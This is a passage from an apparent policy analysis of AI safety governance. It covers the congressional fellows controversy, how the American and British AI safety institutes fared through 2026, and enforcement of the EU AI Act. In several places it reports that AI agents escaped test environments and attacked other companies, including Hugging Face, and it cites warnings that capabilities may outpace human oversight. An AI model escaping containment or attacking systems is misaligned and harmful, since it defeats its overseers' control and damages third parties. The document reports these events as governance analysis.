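Critics in Politico's 2023 coverage made several accusations, and the evidence for them differs. The first was about priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that attention to extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy for Biden's White House, thought Congress might focus on AI only once, and that a bill about the wrong risk would use up that chance.

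The second accusation was that the network's policies would help particular companies, because large firms can afford to comply with a licensing system more easily than new ones. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers with less dangerous systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". This disagreement makes it less likely that the companies shared a commercial plan, though a rule can favour a company that never asked for it.

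The third accusation was conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called the funder's influence covert, which is an exaggeration, because Horizon published its fellows' biographies on its website and Politico used them. But Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

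Zwetsloot said that Horizon has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while adding that they need not hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme with that origin will probably attract more applicants who share the funder's concerns.

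The strongest reply is that government needs more technical expertise. Both critics and supporters of the network told Politico that Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said that government should ideally have its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists cannot overpower it, and hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary. Other organisations, such as TechCongress, also provide technical staff. TechCongress placed its January 2026 fellows with members of both parties, including the Democratic senator Mark Warner and the Republican representative Julie Fedorchak. If Congress strictly applied Stretton's rule, it would lose AI fellows from any funder that cares about AI policy, and its members might then rely more on company lobbyists to explain AI.

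Defenders also point out that the industry spends far more. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who don't. That is over three times what Horizon received in three years. This spending is evidence against the claim that safety donors dominate AI politics, but it doesn't address Stretton's objection. A lobbyist has to ask a senator's office for a meeting, whereas a fellow already works there and may help to draft the bill. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow, which is probably the best safeguard if the supervisors know enough to notice a slanted draft.

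By 2026 critics were writing less about fellows and more about Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further and alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for an AI slowdown around the Hugging Face attack. Its evidence is mostly past jobs, donations and accounts on an effective altruist web forum. This shows that many of the people know one another, as you would expect in a small field, but not that they planned a campaign together.

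The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called groups linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a White House memo accused it of putting shrimp before families, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Critics of the administration told Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that these attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI. They may have, but they were also useful to a government that wanted to discredit particular advisers. Effective altruism is an easy target because it has no leader or spokesperson to respond on its behalf.

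### When backing becomes a liability

A movement's support normally protects an official by raising M. It can also raise G, because the government's supporters like to see someone they regard as an opponent dismissed. Backing becomes a liability when it raises G more than M. The AI safety network is at particular risk of this because its money and personal connections are easy to find, but it has few voters who would punish the government for a dismissal. Australian femocrats also had a hostile label, but the women's movement backed them.

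Leicht thinks policymakers once welcomed AI safety experts as neutral guides to a subject they knew they didn't understand. Now an aide can find in one search which side an expert took on SB 1047, a disputed California AI safety bill, and that may be enough to discredit the expert's advice. Renaming the cause won't help much if the same people ask for the same rules.

Officials with this kind of record have little legal protection. Neither a fellow on a nonprofit's payroll nor an official in a Schedule Policy/Career post has civil service tenure. The government can therefore remove either one after a newspaper suggests that they served a company's interests, without having to prove it.

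Rules that sound neutral can exclude a whole group. Some bills in Congress would license independent organisations to evaluate AI systems. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, describes second-hand reports of draft conditions that would require evaluators to be for-profit, bar them from hiring people who had recently left a leading laboratory, and forbid them to take money from funders with ties to one. Not all of them would apply to every nonprofit. Each condition has a plausible purpose, since an evaluator should not depend on the companies it examines. Together they could exclude METR and Apollo, two nonprofits with long experience of testing advanced models, and leave the government with evaluators who know less.

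Leicht's remedy is many separate funders and organisations, including conservative ones, so that opponents cannot treat AI safety as one faction's project. He doubts, for example, that they could convincingly portray a security hawk such as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as an effective altruist. The disability movement benefited from similar variety when Evan Kemp, a Republican, defended the Section 504 regulation to Bush's office. But Kemp already had a friend there, and new organisations need time to build such trust. Leicht warns that a fund set up shortly before an election will be too weak for a serious fight.

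## The American and British AI safety institutes compared

In early November 2023, during a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. Neither institute had a statutory basis or the power to give orders to AI companies, and both hired people from AI laboratories and the AI safety network. They are a good pair to compare because they started out similar but then worked under very different governments, although two cases can't show which of the many differences between them mattered.

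### How the two institutes began

Britain started first, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to build very powerful AI. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute would test models for four things: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of a system.

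The paper also limited the institute's role. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

Several of the British institute's leaders came from AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, and had led governance work at OpenAI. In 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, also made her his adviser on AI. Few of the insider advocates in the earlier cases had such direct access to a head of government. The institute adds a technical allowance to the ordinary civil service salary. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered senior researchers up to about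 £145,000, far more than most officials earn but much less than a leading laboratory pays.

Reich (2025), a political philosopher at Stanford University, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025 and described it in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. In 2023 Joe Biden's White House had agreed with leading AI companies that the government could test their new models before release. Reich thinks the companies agreed readily because they could then say that someone else had checked their models, which might help them if a model later caused a disaster. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department several tasks on AI safety. The department created the institute to do much of this work and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

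The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. Paul Christiano, who took charge of the tests, is a fairly clear case of an insider advocate. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit to study how to keep advanced AI under human control.

The institute was short of money from the start. Reich says Congress never authorised or funded it and that it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, so Reich probably exaggerates a little. He thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford kept paying him while he was on loan, much as nonprofits pay for fellows in federal agencies.

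When an official on temporary assignment leaves, the institute loses his experience. Reich considered staying but left in January 2025, partly because he was unsure what would happen to the institute and partly to spend the rest of his sabbatical on other work. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts this sort of choice from people who doubt that their influence will last.

### What Trump's return ended and what it left

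Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The order had required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its own safety tests. The revocation ended that requirement, but the American institute survived because the Commerce Department did not need the order to keep running an office inside one of its own agencies.

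In March 2025 Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn from the testing arrangement, and most of the staff hired under Biden were still there. Kelly and a few others had left by choice. Reich's main worry was a government-wide plan to dismiss "probationary" employees, recent hires without full job protection, who could be nearly everyone in an office barely a year old. A new body's staff are therefore least likely to have civil service tenure at its first change of government, when the body may need that protection most.

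In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the center would both evaluate and enhance American innovation in AI. These aims can conflict, since an evaluator who is supposed to help a product succeed may hesitate to report its faults.

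The center continued to test models. In September 2025 and May 2026, it published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and described serious security weaknesses in them. The findings were useful to firms considering the models, and they also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American ones. The renaming is best described as partial conversion, because the staff kept doing similar tests but the government now valued the results for a different reason.

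### Burns, Fall and the end of publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center, then dropped him within days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, where his research included how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Accounts differ on why Burns left. A department official told Mitchell that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still joining. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that he had to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The *Post*'s version is plausible, because the administration was in an open dispute with the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Burns had barely started work, and none of the accounts mentions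 a complaint about what he did.

If the *Post* is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. This is a serious problem for a testing body, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and most people who understand those models well have worked for one of those companies. A government that rules out former employees of any company it is in a dispute with will soon run short of candidates.

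His replacement, Chris Fall, was a safer choice politically. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director while still running the rest of the agency.

The center's largest loss of influence came during Fall's short term. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The institute had been created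 partly to test models for the danger of cyberattacks, but these three agencies now led that work.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the center. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two of Trump's senior officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings. An evaluation can show how capable or insecure a model is without detailing how it breaks into a network, as the DeepSeek reports had done. Some secrecy is reasonable, since those details could help attackers. Budd accepted the NSA's role and asked that the center be allowed to work alongside it and publish where possible. In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

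### Closer to the White House

Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, and the center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, NIST, adopted the term throughout. NIST's main page on AI, updated at the end of September, is now called *Super intelligence* (2017). The center's second renaming is therefore weaker evidence of a new purpose than the first, which came with Lutnick's attack on earlier policy.

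In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials, and that it answers to the president and his chief of staff.

A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the center, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

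Critics fear that political staff will now influence findings on topics such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center will soften or withhold results that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Their argument resembles the Australian femocrats' case for putting their office in the prime minister's department.

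But the women's office mainly needed ministers to listen to it, while a testing body also needs outsiders to believe its results. They have less reason to believe them if a president who has promised to win an AI race can see the results first and decide whether anyone else sees them. An informal arrangement is also hard to check, since there may be no order for Congress to read or a court to review. If the optimists are right, the center should soon get a larger budget, a permanent director and permission to publish. At the end of November, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) still put its allocation at about $10 million a year, although three weeks is too short for a budget to change.

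### The bill to put the American center into law

A bill in Congress would give the center a firmer legal basis by establishing it in statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

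The House Science Committee approved the bill that month by 29 votes to 0. Its record, *Full Committee Markup*, shows that members readily expanded the center's duties to include work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research without people.

Committee members did not agree on the center's funding. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. The unanimous vote therefore shows support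 for the center's existence, but perhaps less for making it as large as Obernolte thinks the work requires.

Even the $20 million would not be guaranteed. An authorisation permits funding, but Congress must still provide the money in a separate spending law, usually every year. Although the statute would make the center harder to abolish, Congress could deprive it of funds, as Australian governments did with the Climate Change Authority.

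FedScoop reported that in July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", because private companies can easily outbid the government. Short tours would bring in current knowledge, but the center would have to keep replacing the people who knew how its tests worked.

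The committee vote is the last reported action on the bill. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte's draft bill with Lori Trahan would also write the center into law, but as part of a much more disputed bargain.

### The British institute under three prime ministers

Labour defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

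This removed part of the original purpose, since the founding paper had included bias among the harms to test for. But the institute kept most of the rest. Kyle warned in his letter that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, the concern that brought many people in the AI safety network to the subject. The institute's work also changed less than the letter might suggest. Its featured work still includes a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people, although the 2023 plan had listed persuasion under harms to society. Reich saw the British renaming as mostly branding, and apart from the work on bias he seems to have been right.

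When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, the institute's director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised the Conservative prime minister Sunak on AI. In October the new government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which was therefore roughly $80 million before the increase. Even if the British government spread the extra £120 million over five years, each year's share would be about three times the American center's allocation. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that £40 million of the new money for AI incidents will go to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue.

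In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's two directors warned Burnham on 29 November about companies using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

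Inc. Russia gives a fuller summary of the argument. The directors relied partly on figures from the companies. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

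The directors cautioned that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress, that AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results, and that many of the figures are the companies' own estimates.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, quoted it to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The prime minister acted on the warning within a day, whereas officials who raise an issue often get no response. That month, the American center had no permanent director and was not publishing.

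The letter was not necessarily a victory for the AI safety network. A neutral expert who had seen the same figures might have written much the same thing, and Burnham may have been looking for a reason to lead on the issue. He had already told the United Nations in September that the institute could help set international standards.

### Britain's access to American models

The British institute cannot force a company to give it a model. Its testers need the developer's permission to examine a model before release, often with some safeguards switched off so they can see what it can do. If the developer refuses, they can test only the public version after release, and they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. The November letter warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

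Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But when a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave no commitment. She replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

The arrangement worked while companies wanted to cooperate and no other government objected. In September 2026 de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

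Politico then found a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

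The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems inconsistent with such a policy unless the Americans had examined Astra first. A review by the developer's own government can be reasonable, because a model that can break into computer networks is sensitive and the Americans might want to fix their own systems before any foreign government sees it. But a long review in Washington could leave the British institute with no time to test the model before release.

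The request had been public for only a few weeks when the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed it. The reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that representatives of Trump and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal. American developers may now share models with the institute if they wish, as they could before the request.

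The inequality set out at the start assumed that the government undoing a rule had inherited it. Here a foreign government interrupted the arrangement, and its procedural burden, L, was almost zero because it only had to ask. A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain to submit it for testing, but a company might delay its British release, especially if the US government had told it not to comply. Narayan instead concludes that Britain must develop more of the technology itself if it wants a greater say.

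### How much each institute has kept

The table compares each institute as it stood at the end of November 2026 with what it was set up to do. "Application" here means testing models before release and publishing the results.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept, under its third name and without a statute | Kept, under its second name and without a statute |
| Purpose | Partly kept: still tests models, but also promotes American innovation and has lost its leading part in cyber testing | Mostly kept: dropped work on bias, kept misuse and loss of control |
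| Resources | Budget unchanged at $10 million, with two directors gone in four months | Much larger budget, with more promised |
| Application | Weakened: no longer publishes its findings | Mostly kept, but companies or Washington can withhold models |

The judgement on American application is the least certain, because a center that tests in secret might be testing more than before. It is clearer that the public has lost access to test results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published results from testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By the summer of 2026 the American center was not publishing such results.

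An unchanged budget of $10 million also covers a shrinking share of the job, because models are now much more capable than in 2024 and can work on their own for much longer, which has made the tests harder to design.

### Why both institutes survived

Party explains some of this, but less than one might expect. The British institute has worked for Conservative and Labour governments that both wanted it, so its record doesn't show how it would fare under a hostile one. The American institute faced a government that disliked the policy it came from. That government changed its purpose and leaders but kept it open. Republicans were also among its best defenders. Obernolte wrote the bill, Babin co-sponsored it and Budd objected to the halt in publication. The pressure came from one part of the executive, while Kratsios, who worked in another, wanted the center to have more money.

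The insiders deserve some of the credit. Most of the American staff stayed after the inauguration, so the new administration inherited a working team. But their connections did not protect them in April 2026, when Burns apparently lost the directorship because of a past job at Anthropic. In Britain, staff from the laboratories brought skill and contacts that made companies willing to work with the institute. They help explain why the institute is good, but ministers had decided to create it before most of these staff arrived.

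National security probably mattered more. Reich thought the American institute's fairly narrow focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks would make it as useful to Trump as to Biden. When the two governments renamed their institutes in 2025, both kept security as a reason for testing, whatever else they dropped. But demand for security protects the testing better than it protects the institute, because a government can value the testing and still give it to another agency. Executive Order 14409 did this when it turned to the NSA, which has more money, cleared staff and a much stronger position in Washington.

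Companies have also wanted both institutes to continue. Their reasons, according to Reich, are reputation and possible legal liability, neither of which depends on who is president. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the center more money and support. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Such support is a poor substitute for authority. Anthropic, despite its support, did not give Britain Mythos 5.1 in September. An institute that tests a company's models and accepts its money for research also has an obvious conflict of interest.

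Alarm about the incidents of 2026 came too late to explain why either institute was still open at the start of that year. It also cannot fully explain the 29–0 vote. The committee voted in June, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, though the government was already worried by then about what models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do. The incidents more plausibly explain later events. Obernolte cited Hugging Face when he asked for a larger budget, and Britain announced its £120 million two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. But the American center had gained neither more money nor a permanent director by the end of November, so alarm seems to help most where the government is already sympathetic.

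A less flattering explanation is that neither institute was worth the trouble of closing. Neither can fine a company or stop a release, so the industry has little reason to campaign against them. Closing the American one would save $10 million, a trivial amount in the federal budget. On this explanation, G in the inequality was very small. If so, giving either institute real powers would make it more useful but also create its first serious opposition.

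### When the institute outlives the rule

When an institute survives, people can overlook the loss of a rule. In the United States, the only binding part of Biden's policy for the most advanced models was the requirement in Executive Order 14110 to report training and test results. That requirement ended in a day, while the AI safety institute continued and attracted most of the later attention.

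Some reporting requirements may now be returning without the center's involvement. On 9 October 2026 Trump's new task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. This covers less than Biden's order, which required companies to provide information while they were still training a model, because they would now report after something had gone wrong. If the new requirement takes effect, an administration that rejected the insiders' original rule will have made its own after events changed the politics.

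Britain, by contrast, has probably the best-funded institute of this kind in the world but has never had a rule for it to apply. The November letter acknowledged that companies still decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable in their products, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. The institute's answer was to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, for openness about automated research and for managing risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* likewise says that Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

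Voluntary standards could later become law, and an institute with three years of test results is better placed than most officials to write them. But until then, each test requires a company's consent, however large the institute's budget. A future British government could also end the arrangement without repealing any law, just by moving the staff to other work and no longer asking companies for models.

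## AI safety rules written into law in the European Union and American states

The European Union, unlike Britain, has a law that requires developers to test their most capable models and answer a regulator's questions. California and New York have narrower laws. The EU law, the AI Act of 2024, is a "regulation" in the European sense, which is closer to a US statute than to a US agency regulation. It applies directly in all 27 member states. It can be amended only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a change and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass it.

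### What the AI Act asks of developers

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that supplies one in Europe must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. No developer needs the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

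These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. Its AI Office, which supervises the developers, spent that year in technical discussions with them about how they assessed risk. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for its own tests, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

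The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

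In November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. It still did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that investigations could follow. Some news reports overstated how far enforcement had gone by calling the requests an investigation.

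The companies may have a good defence, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply to testing as such, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies. If the companies win, the most alarming incidents of 2026 will fall outside the strictest AI law in force, even though no part of it has been repealed.

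### The AI Office and its one-year contracts

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in 2024. The decision, published on EUR-Lex, placed the office in the department for communications networks, content and technology and made it subject to that department's annual plan, so the office is not an independent agency. The Act gives enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which could reorganise the office without amending those powers.

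In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Two years later it had only just passed 140, according to figures from Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of the staff worked in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave the figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules.

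The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected to add about 40 in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people work on general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

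The terms of the new jobs matter as much as their number. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers a one-year first contract that can be extended to a total of six years if the budget allows. Someone who joins in 2027 would have to leave by 2033 or find another kind of post. In Gailmard and Patty's model, such terms give officials little reason to master a complicated job. The preamble to a 2026 amendment to the Act states that the office needs enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise", but the preamble does not bind the Commission.

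The advertisement is also for people who can test models for dangerous abilities, keep them aligned with human intentions or assess the risk of losing control of them. Many people with these skills work at AI companies or in the AI safety network. But applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass the Commission's standard tests, which rules out most staff of the American laboratories. The office can draw on outside advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

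### Who put the safety duties in the Act

The officials who drafted the Commission's original 2021 proposal left out rules for general-purpose models. They regulated AI by its use, so software for sorting job applications would face strict rules but the model underneath it would not. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the AI safety network, campaigned to close this gap. National governments began to address it in the Council, and the Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid.

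France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation in November 2023. Mistral, a promising French developer, lobbied against binding rules. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on some binding rules, and in December the two sides agreed on the present light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Commission officials helped find the wording, but the duties exist mainly because legislators wanted them and campaigners had already prepared the case for them.

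Officials had more influence over the details. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves most of the detail on how to do so to a code of practice, which the AI Office had to organise. The office chose independent experts to chair the drafting and invited comments from almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

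The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the work on assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the work on how companies should govern those risks. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up the British institute. None of them held a permanent government post, so they were not insider advocates in the strict sense, but they had an insider advocate's most useful power, that of drafting the text.

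Their influence shows in how Virkkunen now describes the law. She told reporters that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. The relevant article requires testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. That expectation comes from the code, which requires its signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code also requires every signatory to examine the risk of losing control of a model, which the Act mentions only indirectly, in its preamble.

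The experts did not get everything they wanted. The AI Office held separate workshops for model developers, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that this gave large companies privileged access. Civil society groups objected that later drafts made it less clear that companies had to assess risks such as discrimination.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The parts of the European system that outside experts and the AI Office shaped most therefore have the weakest legal form. The Commission could encourage a less strict code without asking the Parliament or the Council to change the law.

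### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The first attempt to revise the Act came before most of it had taken effect. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission refused and published the code of practice a week later. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that it presented as simplification. The table compares the effects of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on different parts of the Act.

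| Part of the Act | Result |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Weakened: companies must support such training but need not ensure a result |
| AI in machinery | Moved out of the Act's main rules and into separate machinery law |
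| Labels in AI-generated content | Four more months for systems already on sale |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | New bans on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |
| Safety duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| Fines and investigations for those models | Unchanged |

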